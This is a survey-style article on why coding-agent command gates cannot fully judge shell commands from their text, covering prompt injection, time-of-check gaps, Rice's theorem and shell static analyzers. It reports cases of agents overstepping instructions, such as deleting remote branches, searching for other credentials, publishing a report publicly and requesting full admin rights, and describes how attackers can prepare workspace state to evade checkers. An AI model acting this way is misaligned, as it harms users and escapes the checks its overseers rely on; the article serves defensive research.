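# Limits of classifying agent shell commands by their external side effects

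## Shell commands, agents and external side effects

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, rewrites it by fixed rules and starts the programs that the line names. Bash is the usual shell on Linux. Programmers have long used shells because one short line can copy a file, run a set of tests, install a library or publish code to a server. A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a programming project. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also do much of their work through shell commands.

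Some of those commands are hard to undo, so the software around the model includes a command gate, which allows a proposed command, refuses it or refers it to a reviewer. Most gates base this decision largely on the command's text. How well this works depends on what the text reveals about external side effects, meaning lasting changes or transmissions beyond the command's own output and the agent's workspace (the project folder).

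*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a permission system for coding agents, divides what an agent's tools can do into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Executing commands is the broadest category, because an unrestricted command runs with the user's privileges and can access the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install software.

### From proposal to kernel

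Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and proposes running `git push origin main`. Git stores the successive versions of a project, and this command sends the line of versions named "main" to the server listed in the project as "origin".

The agent proposes a command as a string of characters. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight production coding agents, models the gate that receives this string as a parser, a set of rules and a choice of confinement. The parser splits the string into simple commands, the rules turn these into a verdict of allow, ask or deny, and the confinement is the set of limits under which the operating system will run the command. The parser and the rules together form the checker. When the verdict is "allow", the gate hands the original string to a shell, which parses it again. All eight agents worked this way.

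According to the tool description in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent's software passes the command to the standard shell, stops it after 120 seconds unless the agent has asked for more time, and returns the command's output and an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The description lists the side effects as "anything the command does", with examples including network calls and package installs. The software does not track which files the command touched.

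The shell then follows a fixed sequence, which the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems describes (The Open Group, 2024). It breaks the input into words and operators, parses these into commands, expands the words (replacing a variable with its value, for example, or a wildcard with the matching file names), connects input and output to any files that the line specifies, and executes the result. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, gives the same order. Little of this applies to the push command, which consists of four plain words, the first of which names the program.

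To run that program, the shell creates a new process, which then replaces its own contents with Git. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026) documents this replacement, which works with either a compiled program or a script that names its interpreter. Git may then start other programs, such as a pre-push hook, a script that a developer has set up to run before every push.

These processes can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. They do this by making system calls, which *syscalls(2)* in the Linux man-pages describes as the fundamental interface between applications and the kernel. Git makes system calls to open the project's files, connect to the server and send data. The server stores the data it lacked and moves its own "main" to the new version, and hooks there may run more programs. The printed output returns to the model, which uses it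 to propose the next command. In the experiments in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this loop could run for up to 60 steps.

The gate classifies a command before the shell expands it or starts any process. The effects that a policy is meant to govern come later, in system calls and on the server. Li writes the effects of a command *s* as Eff(*s*, σ), where the state σ consists of the workspace, the files outside it and the environment (the settings that programs inherit). A checker that works from text alone has *s* but must make assumptions about σ.

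### Kinds of external side effect

Horowitz and Heer (2026) present *ShellVis*, a tool that shows programmers what a script does while they write it. They list file access, network access, starting and stopping other processes, and device access among the effects a shell script can have. For a command gate, it helps to divide the external effects by where and when they occur.

A local write outside the workspace changes something on the user's machine beyond the project, such as a settings file in the home directory or a system-wide program. A network read fetches something from elsewhere. A network transmission sends out data from the user's side, such as source code or a password. A change on a remote service alters what other people or systems depend on, as when a command deletes a database row or moves a branch on a shared server. A deferred effect occurs when a command leaves behind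 something that acts later. Wu and colleagues have their reviewer look for behavior set up to run at a later install, build, commit or startup.

These kinds overlap. Network reads and transmissions are especially hard to tell apart, because every read begins with a request, and the address in the request can carry data. Horowitz and Heer add that even an innocuous-looking request may cost money on a paid service or use up a quota. Deferred effects reach outside the workspace only later. For example, Git's documentation describes hooks as programs that Git triggers at certain points, kept in a particular directory that is inside the repository by default. Writing a hook there changes only the workspace. The external effect comes when a later command, which may look routine, triggers the hook.

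The table below applies the division to ten ordinary commands. "Yes" means the effect is part of what the command normally does. "Depends" means that whether the effect occurs depends on the arguments, the settings or the remote server. "Via code" means the effect occurs only through other programs or scripts that the command starts. The entries assume that each name runs the standard program and that the files are on a local disk.

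| Command | Local write outside workspace | Network read | Network transmission | Change on remote service | Deferred effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files (`ls`) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Copy a file (`cp`) | depends | no | no | no | depends |
| Show repository status (`git status`) | via code | via code | via code | via code | via code |
| Record a new version (`git commit`) | via code | via code | via code | via code | via code |
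| Run the tests (`pytest`) | via code | via code | via code | via code | via code |
| Install a package (`pip install`) | yes | yes | via code | via code | yes |
| Push a branch (`git push`) | via code | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| Query a web address (`curl`) | depends | yes | depends | depends | depends |
| Submit data to a web address (`curl`) | depends | yes | yes | depends | depends |
| Schedule a job (`crontab`) | yes | no | no | no | yes |

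Only the first row is clear-cut. The status command exists to display information, but according to Git's manual page, it also refreshes the index, a file in which Git caches facts about the project's files, and by default writes the new version to disk. That write stays inside the repository, so it is not external. But a repository's settings can also name a helper program that reports to Git which files have changed, and that helper can do anything a program can do. Running tests is an even clearer case because it runs the project's own code.

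The push row shows a different difficulty, because a push's external effects are certain and usually the whole purpose of the command. According to Git's manual page, a push sends the data the server lacks and updates references there, or deletes them when given suitable arguments. Whether a push is welcome depends largely on the destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checking, before a push runs, whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for one destination can be a leak if sent to another.

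Whether a command has external side effects is separate from whether it is harmful. Pushing to the team's own server is external but usually wanted, while deleting a week of unsaved work inside the project is harmful but not external. Reading a password file is an intermediate case because it changes and sends nothing, but the contents could be sent later. Wu and colleagues record such reads for that reason, even when nothing follows. A gate that checks only for external side effects will miss some harm and stop some useful work, however accurately it detects those effects.

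### Why agents propose harmful commands

An agent can run a harmful command even when the user isn't malicious. Wu and colleagues assume a benign request and name three possible causes of harm: the agent makes a mistake, it goes beyond what the user intended, or untrusted text redirects it.

When an agent makes a mistake, it misjudges what a command will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that assumes a shared resource is a test copy. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that places agents in realistic project folders, gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine in development but can be catastrophic in production, though the text of the command may be the same in both.

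An agent overreaches when it understands the goal but goes beyond its instructions to reach it. Anthropic's internal log of incidents has several examples. One agent, asked to clean up old branches, deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. In similar later cases, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and reached for a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing data. The boundary between overreach and honest mistakes is unclear. Anthropic counts the deletion of remote branches as overreach but also attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction.

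Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it away from its user's wishes. *Authority Is Not a String* lists the places in a project where such text can sit, including the README, instruction files that the agent loads automatically, and the output of earlier commands. When a command results from prompt injection, somebody else has chosen its aim and perhaps its wording. A checker then faces an opponent who can adapt to it, which is not the case when the command results from a mistake or overreach.

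Anthropic adds a fourth possible cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, but wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Whatever the cause, the gate should stop the command.

SABER includes all three causes and tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, on 716 tasks. The best model finished only 31.0 percent of the tasks safely, and every model caused harm in more than 54 percent. The benchmark's designers built the tasks around hazards, and newer models have since appeared, so the figures do not measure how often agents do harm in daily use. The results do show that agents can cause harm without an attacker. In one of the benchmark's three scenarios, the request is reasonable, the project contains no planted instruction, and the danger comes from which of several methods the agent chooses.

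The causes also differ in how easily a gate catches them. Anthropic tested its classifier, a language model that judges Claude Code's actions, on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It missed 17 percent of the overreach cases and 5.7 percent of the synthetic attempts. With only 52 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overreach miss rate is wide, from about 9 to 30 percent. A higher miss rate for overreach is still plausible, because overreach looks like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far.

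### The two errors of a command gate

A gate can fail in two directions. It over-allows when it permits a command whose effects break the policy. In Li's terms this happens when Eff(*s*, σ) contains a prohibited effect and the verdict is nevertheless "allow". The opposite error is the escalation of a harmless command, which costs a reviewer's time; an outright refusal of a harmless command belongs with it. Each error has its own rate:

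- over-allow rate = harmful commands permitted ÷ all harmful commands
- escalation rate = harmless commands referred or refused ÷ all harmless commands

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands in a week, 950 of them harmless and 50 harmful. A gate that permits everything has an escalation rate of zero and is right about 95 percent of the commands, but it lets all 50 harmful ones run. A gate that refers everything has an over-allow rate of zero but automates nothing. A third gate refers 19 of the harmless commands and 40 of the harmful ones, so its escalation rate is 2 percent (19 of 950) and its over-allow rate is 20 percent (10 of 50). Readers need both rates to distinguish this gate from the other two.

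Real gates differ in how they trade false alarms against misses. Li tested Codex on ordinary commands under a policy that permitted only reading, and found that it escalated about 23 percent of 161 harmless commands and over-allowed 2 of 316 that broke the policy. Cline, which Li measured with the agent's own standard check instead of the common policy, escalated none of the 161 but over-allowed 219 of the 316, so it would look better than Codex on escalation figures alone. The trade-off can also shift within a single product. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, blocked 8.5 percent of benign actions and missed 6.6 percent of real overreaching ones. Adding a second stage that examined the flagged actions more deliberately cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to the 17 percent already mentioned.

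Even the pair of rates leaves out how common harmful commands are. In the invented week, the third gate sends its reviewer 59 commands, of which 40 deserve attention. If the agent instead proposed 10,000 commands, only 5 of them harmful, and the gate's rates stayed the same, the reviewer would receive about 204 commands, of which 4 would be harmful. About 98% of referrals would then be false alarms.

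False-block rates also look much smaller when counted per command than per task. Wu and colleagues count per task, scoring a harmless task as blocked if the approver stops the command that completes it even once. If a gate wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, about 45 percent of tasks that take 60 commands will have at least one wrongful stop.

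## Why the text of a command does not settle its effects

A command's effects depend on both the command string *s* and the state σ of the machine, but a text-based checker receives only *s*. Suppose that the effects Eff(*s*, σ₁) are all permitted, but Eff(*s*, σ₂) includes a prohibited one. The checker returns the same verdict in both states because its input is the same. An "allow" verdict allows a prohibited effect in σ₂, while "ask" or "deny" stops a harmless command in σ₁. A better parser or a stronger language model cannot remove this error if it works from *s* alone.

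### One build command in two workspaces

Wu and colleagues give an example with two workspaces that differ only in their Makefiles, the files from which the build tool Make reads named recipes, or targets. In both, a user asks an agent to remove the old build output and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This command runs the target named "clean" and then, if that succeeds, the default target. In one workspace, the clean target deletes `build/`, a folder that the next build will recreate. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's history.

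By convention, a clean target removes only generated files, so a checker that allows this command will usually be right. But nothing enforces the convention, so the checker's decision is in effect a guess about σ based on the target's name. The deletion in this example stays inside the workspace, but the same command text would have an external side effect if the clean target uploaded a file.

Suppose agents propose this command in many workspaces, some with a harmful Makefile, and a gate allows it at random with probability *q*. The gate's expected over-allow rate is then *q* and its expected escalation rate is 1 − *q*, so the two add up to 1 whatever the share of harmful Makefiles. To lower both, the gate needs information that differs between the workspaces.

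*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a gate uses only the information *I* it has before it acts and misses violations with probability at most β, the lowest false-block rate it can achieve is a function of β fixed by *I*, written roc_I(β). Randomizing or combining rules that use the same information cannot get below this rate. For the build command, the function is 1 − β. More information never raises the rate, but can lower it only if the added information helps separate harmful cases from harmless ones. The theorem covers a single decision and assumes that the gate does not influence what the agent proposes, but real agents often respond to a refusal by trying something else.

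Some gates do take part of the state as input. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a gate for structured tool calls, in which the agent fills in the arguments of a predefined operation instead of writing a shell command. The gate receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and one of its four rules checks whether a cancellation is eligible. This is practical because the designers know in advance which records matter to each operation. With a shell command, the relevant part of σ depends on which program the command starts and can be almost anywhere.

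### Where the missing information sits

Much of what determines a command's effects is in the code it starts. A command that runs a Python script contains the script's path but none of its contents. In one SABER task that Wu and colleagues ran, the agent starts a script included in the project, whose name suggests that it checks dependencies. The script reads a credentials file and tries to send it out. Neither the user's request nor the command indicates this. With build and test tools, the command may name only a target, or nothing at all, and the tool then finds the recipes or tests in the project's files. A recipe can in turn start a compiled program, which is much harder to read than a script.

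An install command names a package and perhaps a version, but the registry that hosts the package determines which code is downloaded, including the package's dependencies. Many installers also let a package run its own code during installation, so the same command can do different things on two consecutive days even if no local file has changed. A lock file, which records exact versions and checksums, can keep the downloaded code the same, but it doesn't describe what that code does.

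Configuration files can change what a familiar program does. As the previous section described, a repository's settings can make Git's status command start a helper program. Li's proposed replacement gate therefore checks a repository's Git configuration as well as the command. Other settings are outside the project, in the user's home directory or in system-wide files.

Programs also inherit environment variables from the process that starts them. The variable PATH lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so it determines which file a bare name such as `git` refers to. Other variables can redirect network traffic through a proxy or set the program that displays long output. A command can also set a variable in its own text, where a checker can read it, but the checker still needs information about how that variable affects the program.

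The options of inspection tools pose a similar problem. Some programs for displaying or searching files accept an argument that names a file to write or another program to start. The argument is part of *s*, but its meaning is in the tool's documentation, and a checker that recognizes only the tool's name will classify the command as reading. Li ran 55 such cases through the checkers of eight coding agents, and each checker allowed between 9 and 47 of them. Better knowledge of each tool can fix many of these errors without access to σ, although the accepted options may vary with the installed version.

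Finally, a command's effects can depend on the remote server it contacts. Li's σ has no component for the server, though a policy about external side effects needs one, and the reference tests ran commands in containers without a network. The server's programmers decide what a request does. By convention, a request that reads a web address changes nothing important, but opening an address can confirm an order or start a job. Depending on the server, a Git push may only store the new version or may also publish a website. Even with access to every file on the user's machine, a gate might still be unable to determine which of these will happen. It can at most judge the destination, as Anthropic's classifier does for pushes.

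An attacker can often alter this information. In Li's threat model, the attacker controls the text that the agent reads, as well as files, scripts, Git metadata and symbolic links inside the workspace. (A symbolic link points to another path, so a write that appears to stay in the project can land outside it.) Whoever plants the instruction that leads to a command may therefore also have prepared the state in which the command runs.

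### Rice's theorem

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) separates two reasons why a security mechanism can fail. It may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no mechanism limited to the same observations can succeed. Or it may lack the computational power to prevent a violation given what it observes. Giving a gate a complete copy of σ, including every script and setting, would remove the first obstacle for everything on the local machine but leave the second.

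Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, is about the behavior of programs rather than their text. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has it. The original theorem covers the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates it for the actions that programs perform, since a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

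The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program *M* and write a new program that does the following:

1. It runs *M* internally, with no outside action.
2. If *M* stops, it sends a network request.

Suppose *M* is any program that sends no network requests, and a new program runs *M* and then sends one. The new program sends the request if and only if *M* stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program sends a network request could therefore also tell whether any such *M* stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same argument works for deleting a file or any other action.

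The limits on predicting a program's effects from its text also apply to shell commands, because a command can run any script through an interpreter and the shell's own language can express any computation. A checker that classified every command correctly would therefore have to do the same for every program.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Anyone can read the program and see how it works, but they would have to settle the conjecture to know whether it is safe.

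If a program performs a forbidden action, running it for long enough will reveal this, but a program that has not done so after a million steps may still do so on the next one. Rules about secrets are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it receives, and shows that no procedure can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. Two outputs that agree so far may diverge later, and when one falls behind, an observer cannot tell whether that run has ended or is just slow.

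Real computers have finite memory, and agents' software stops commands after a time limit. With a limit of *T* steps, the question becomes decidable, because the gate can run the program in isolation for *T* steps and watch what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than this trial run. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing otherwise. If the checker returns its verdict early enough for the program to act on it within *T* steps, the verdict is wrong.

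Checkers may still err rarely despite these limits. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple simulated machine and found that 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test run of 8 steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while runs of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random instructions are a poor model of what a coding agent writes, and Pérez-Acle does not offer the figures as estimates for deployed agents. The figures do suggest that programs whose behavior is hard to detect rarely arise by chance. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, though no general method constructs such guards.

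When an agent makes a mistake or oversteps its instructions, missing information is probably a more common obstacle than undecidability. The Makefile in the two-workspace example could be a few lines long, and a checker that read it could easily classify the command. Undecidability matters more under prompt injection, where an attacker may write a program to evade the checker.

### Exact answers and safe approximations

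Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must handle every program, so a gate can avoid it by limiting which programs it accepts. Amer and colleagues note that exact answers are available for programs guaranteed to stop within a number of steps computable from their text. Exact answers are also available for rules about the text itself, such as a ban on certain phrases, but such rules may not match the effects people care about. Restricting a program's format does not help if the permitted format can still express any computation. For shell commands, a useful restriction might admit a few simple tools with known options and exclude interpreters and build tools. Even then, the verdict depends on assumptions about σ, such as that each name runs the standard program.

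A gate can also accept a wider range of commands if it gives up on classifying all of them. Let *P* be the set of harmless programs and *O* the smaller set that the gate must let through to be useful. Pérez-Acle shows that the gate needs only a set *A* whose membership it can check, with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The gate admits the programs in *A* and refuses or refers everything else. This is a safe approximation because it never admits a harmful program, though it also stops the harmless ones outside *A*. The Linux kernel uses the same approach for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside the kernel. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe. Some analyzers for shell scripts also work this way.

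A cruder approximation rejects more harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, using every model of a certain simple kind with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted a harmful model. It admitted 71.9 percent of the harmless ones at three states but only 47.3 percent at five, because larger models more often contain a forbidden action that they never reach. Better rules would admit more harmless programs, but never all. For any sound set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program of about the same length that the rules fail to admit. The program searches for a proof of its own safety under those rules and misbehaves only if it finds one. Since the rules are sound, no such proof exists, and the program never misbehaves.

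A third approach avoids prediction. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one before it happens. Sandboxes and egress control use this idea, and how well they work depends on whether they intercept every action.

### The gap between checking and running

Suppose the gate reads the Makefile and correctly classifies the clean target as harmless. That classification is based on Eff(*s*, σ) for the state σ at the time of the check, but the shell runs the command later, when σ may have changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

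Between the check and the run, an editor may save a new version of the file, another agent may be working in the same folder, or a background process left by an earlier command may change something. The delay is longer when the gate refers the command to a person, who might answer ten minutes later. One part of a single-line command can also change a file that a later part will run.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents the first study of this problem in agents built on language models. Its benchmark has 66 realistic tasks in which an agent may check something, such as a file or a server's response, that changes before the agent uses it. Combining prompt rewriting, monitoring of the state for changes and tool fusion lowered the rate of such vulnerabilities in executed trajectories from 12 to 8 percent. The study covers agents' checks in general, so these figures are not error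 rates for command gates.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted mainly to this subject. Rashidi also identifies a broader fault that recurs across the field, in which software checks an authorization once and then trusts it indefinitely. An allowlist entry is an extreme example, because a person judges a command once and the gate then permits it in every later state of the machine.

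As one defense, Rashidi suggests validating the state again immediately before use, which shortens the gap between the check and the command. To close that gap, the software must also keep the relevant state from changing until the command has finished, for instance by running the command on a private copy of the files.

### Measured boundaries of one gate

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) studies a gate that uses both *s* and part of σ. One component translates the command into a structured record of the operation and its targets. It follows symbolic links to find each target's real location, and if the command gives a program by its path, it fingerprints the file. When it cannot determine what a construct will do, it reports this instead of guessing. Seven rules then turn the record into a verdict of allow, ask or deny. Each approval is valid once and tied to the arguments,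 the identity of the files and a fingerprint of their content, so an altered or repeated request fails.

The gate gave the expected verdict on all 61 cases of a fixed test set, in two rounds. Jing wrote both the rules and the tests, and the set is small, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the gate handles commands in general. The verdicts also depended on the state of the files. In one run, an earlier test had damaged the disk image, and the gate could no longer recognize that a second path led to a protected location. It got 59 of the 61 cases right and wrongly allowed the other two. Restoring the image brought the score back to 61. Jing also planted 50 faults in the gate, one at a time, and the tests caught 46 of them. Deleting a single decoy file raised that to 47, because a wildcard then matched different files.

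Jing then connected the gate to the software that runs commands and gave it 65 scripts, 57 harmful and 8 harmless. Without the gate, 25 of the harmful scripts had their prohibited effect, but with it none did, and all the harmless scripts ran. This worked only because the gate read the scripts' contents. If it had been given just the command that starts a script, it would have had only a file path to evaluate. For comparison, Jing ran the scripts under AppArmor, a Linux facility that restricts what programs can access, with a profile expressing the same policy. Eight of the 25 effects still occurred, partly because a profile that lets a program write to an area cannot stop it from destroying what is there.

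The results also depended on how the software handled "ask" verdicts. In the main experiment, it stopped only scripts that the gate denied. When it also stopped scripts that received an "ask" verdict, it blocked all 8 harmless scripts, because the gate had returned "ask" for comments and other boilerplate lines. Removing those lines before the check let the harmless scripts through again without reducing protection.

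A harder test used 216 cases translated from an older Windows benchmark. The gate allowed 30 commands that it should have stopped according to the benchmark. In 11 of these, the harm was in a document or script, and the test case contained only a command that referred to it. Jing attributes 9 others to translation errors and the remaining 10 to differences in how the two systems protect files. Jing considers only those 10 to be possible blind spots of the gate.

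Some of the gate's limits come from its design. It evaluates each statement in a sequence separately, so it ignores variables set by earlier statements. It also models only files and programs, not network effects, so it cannot distinguish a routine download from a leak. A cautious rule partly compensates by sending any action without a file target to a reviewer. When Jing relaxed this rule for commands that only print text, the gate began to permit a recursive deletion, because it had failed to identify the deletion's target and treated the command as having none. An additional safeguard fixed that case.

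## Static analysis of shell programs

Some tools from programming-language research analyze a whole script, whereas Jing's gate handles each statement on its own. These tools use static analysis, which draws conclusions about a program from its text without running it. Most of them look for bugs or speed up data processing, and few were designed for agents, but they too must predict what a shell program will do.

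### A formal semantics for the shell

An analyzer needs an exact account of what each construct in the language does. The POSIX standard describes the shell in prose and leaves many details open, using the word "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times in the parts that concern the shell. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, turned this prose into Smoosh, a set of formal rules that also works as a shell. Each rule takes a state and a command, and gives the new state and whatever remains of the command after one small step:

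⟨σ, *c*⟩ → ⟨σ′, *c*′⟩

Here σ includes the shell's variables and options as well as the operating system's files and processes. A second set of rules covers expansion. The two sets depend on each other because expanding a word can require the shell to run another command and insert its output.

Smoosh's rules interact with the operating system only through an interface of 40 calls. Greenberg and Blatt wrote two versions of this interface. One makes real system calls, and the other simulates files and processes so that a programmer can step through a script without changing anything on the machine. The designer of an analyzer could also use the rules as a reference to prove that the analyzer's predictions include every behavior the rules allow.

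Formal rules can be wrong too, so Greenberg and Blatt tested theirs against existing shells. Smoosh passed all 418 of the official POSIX suite's tests that do not depend on language settings. Bash failed 4 of them in its strict POSIX mode and 8 in its normal mode, and dash, Debian's default shell, failed 20. A second suite, which checks for 91 known bugs, found one in Smoosh and 16 in Bash. Smoosh also passed all 161 of Greenberg and Blatt's own tests, while the other shells failed between 30 and 77. This result is weaker evidence, since some of the tests came from bugs they had fixed while developing Smoosh.

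A command gate needs a model of the shell that will run the command, which is often Bash. Shells differ where the standard leaves a choice, and Smoosh models one option. For example, some shells let a `break` inside a function end a loop outside it, but Smoosh does not by default. Smoosh also ignores language settings and uses dash's parser, which lacks some common Bash extensions.

A more basic limit is that the rules determine which external program the shell starts and with which arguments, but not what that program does. Smoosh's simulated mode cannot run external programs, and it records which files exist but not their contents.

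### How an analyzer follows a script

Symbolic execution applies rules like these to values the analyzer does not know. A symbol stands for every value a variable might have, and the analyzer records the conditions under which the script reaches each point. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026) presents SaSh, an analyzer of this kind.

SaSh stores a value as a known string or as a symbol with a known beginning, a known end and a range for how many words the shell may split it into. It also maps paths to states, such as file, directory or deleted. At a branch, SaSh follows both outcomes with separate copies of the state, and later merges copies that no longer differ. It goes through a loop three times by default, or once for each item if it knows the list.

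When the script calls an external program, SaSh looks up a specification of that program. This has three parts: what the call requires, what is true after it succeeds and what is true after it fails. For `cat p`, which prints a file, they are roughly:

- required: *p* is a file
- after success: *p* is a file that the script has read, and the output is some string *x*
- after failure: nothing further is known

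SaSh then passes the collected conditions to a solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. If a requirement cannot hold on some path through the script, SaSh issues a warning.

The following script counts the lines of a contact list that contain an @ sign, saves the count and passes the file to a program in the project:

```
mkdir -p build
grep '@' contacts.txt | wc -l > "build/$NAME"
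./summarize "build/$NAME" && echo finished
```

The first line is easy, since the specification of `mkdir -p` implies that `build` is a directory if the command succeeds.

In the second line, the vertical bar is a pipe, which sends the output of `grep` to `wc`. An analyzer can describe the text passing through a pipe by its form. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes types for this purpose, written as regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings). In this script, `grep` outputs lines that contain an @ sign, and `wc -l` outputs their count. The analyzer can therefore determine that the saved file will contain a number, but not which one.

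The analyzer also cannot determine where the file will be, because the script never sets NAME and the value comes from the environment. It represents the path as "build/" followed by a symbol. If NAME is empty, the path refers to the directory itself and the write fails. A plain file name will normally put the file in `build`, but a value with parent-directory references, or an existing symbolic link, could put it elsewhere. The analyzer must therefore report "unknown" for whether the write stays inside the workspace. A gate that could read the variable and inspect the path could determine this.

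The third line is harder to analyze. The quotation marks ensure that `./summarize` receives one argument, which can't be mistaken for an option because it begins with "build/". The `&&` ensures that the script prints "finished" only if the program succeeds. But `./summarize` belongs to this project, so no library of specifications is likely to describe it. It might print a sentence or upload the contact list. If NAME is `count.txt` and the program only prints, the script is harmless, but an analyzer that looks only at the program's name must again return "unknown".

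### Installation scripts in Debian

The CoLiS project applied symbolic execution to the scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs when it installs, upgrades or removes software. These scripts run with full administrative rights, so mistakes in them can damage the whole system. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) covers 28,814 scripts from 12,592 packages. About 99 percent of the scripts used the POSIX shell language.

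One tool for analyzing Debian package scripts translates each script into a smaller, less ambiguous language, then computes a formula that relates the file tree before the script runs to the tree afterward. For instance, the analysis showed that one package's script fails if a certain settings path is a directory, because the script's delete command removes only files. The tool also combines scripts into scenarios that follow Debian's rules for installation and removal, which have 39 possible paths. To check whether a script can safely run twice, it compares the effect of one run with that of two.

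Becker and colleagues reported more than 150 violations of Debian's policy, and maintainers had fixed more than half of them by publication. These are confirmed practical results, but they do not show how many violations the software missed. The translator also rejected 23 percent of scripts because they used features it did not support, including some wildcards and redirections.

Debian's scripts are unusually regular, which made them easier to analyze. The software could work out the values of most variables in advance, and no script used recursive functions. Outside this setting, the early version of CoLiS did much worse. Its interpreter passed only 8 of 161 tests run by Greenberg and Blatt, mostly because it lacked features. CoLiS also assumes that no other process changes the files while a script runs, and its model of path resolution omits symbolic links along the path. A gate could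 not safely make either simplification about an agent's workspace.

### Finding destructive bugs

SaSh accepts more of the shell language than CoLiS and searches for eight kinds of mistake, such as deleting a critical folder or overwriting a file that nothing has read. One test case is an updater for the game platform Steam that wiped users' files in 2015. The updater stored its own location in a variable. If it failed to find that location, the variable was empty, and a delete command 342 lines later applied to the whole disk instead of one folder. SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds by following the path from the failed lookup to the delete command.

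Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 programs with 116 documented bugs, collected from bug trackers, programming forums and similar sources. SaSh found 115 of the bugs within a minute per program, 97 of them within a second. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, gave a relevant warning for 42. When they changed the text of the affected programs without changing their behavior, SaSh found all 42 bugs and ShellCheck found none.

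Six of the 61 programs came from users' reports about Claude's command-line agent, including cases where it deleted a home directory. These six were one to four lines long and contained eight bugs. SaSh detected all eight, taking at most 0.12 seconds per program. This suggests that symbolic execution can be fast enough to check an agent's short commands before they run, at least for known kinds of accident.

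The 99 percent detection rate is probably optimistic for new programs, because Lazarek and colleagues identified the eight kinds of mistake by reviewing the same benchmarks. SaSh's results on open-source code are better evidence. It found 70 previously unknown bugs across 44 projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, and maintainers had accepted 27 fixes when the paper was written.

SaSh's rate of false warnings is less certain. It gave none on the repaired versions of the 61 programs. Lazarek and colleagues also ran it on 119 correct scripts, but reported only how long it took. SaSh finished 77 of these within a second and 110 within a minute, but had not finished three after an hour.

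The one bug that SaSh missed depended on intent. A Debian tool printed a list of packages and then deleted the folder the user had given it. Deleting a folder named by the user is often what a script should do, so SaSh does not warn about it by default. An agent's overreach is difficult to detect for the same reason, because a command may make its effect clear without showing whether the user wanted it.

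Rice's theorem rules out an exact answer for every script, so an analyzer must err toward false alarms or missed problems. SaSh errs toward missed problems because almost any script could do damage in a sufficiently strange environment, and programmers would ignore a tool that flagged nearly every script. It therefore assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests for failure, and that a program without a specification has no effect. In the three-line example, it would treat `./summarize` as harmless.

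A gate built on SaSh would have to replace "no effect" with "unknown" and escalate the command. The published tests do not measure how often this would happen. Coding agents often run build tools and project scripts, so the escalation rate could be high even with perfect analysis of the shell language.

### Writing specifications of programs

The PaSh project developed specifications for a different purpose. PaSh speeds up scripts by dividing their input among processor cores, which is correct only for certain commands. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, describe its four classes:

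- stateless commands, which process each line separately, as `grep` usually does
- parallelizable pure commands, such as `wc`, which remember something across lines but whose partial results can be combined
- non-parallelizable pure commands, such as `sha256sum`, which computes a checksum of its whole input
- side-effectful commands, which change the file system or depend on something other than their input.

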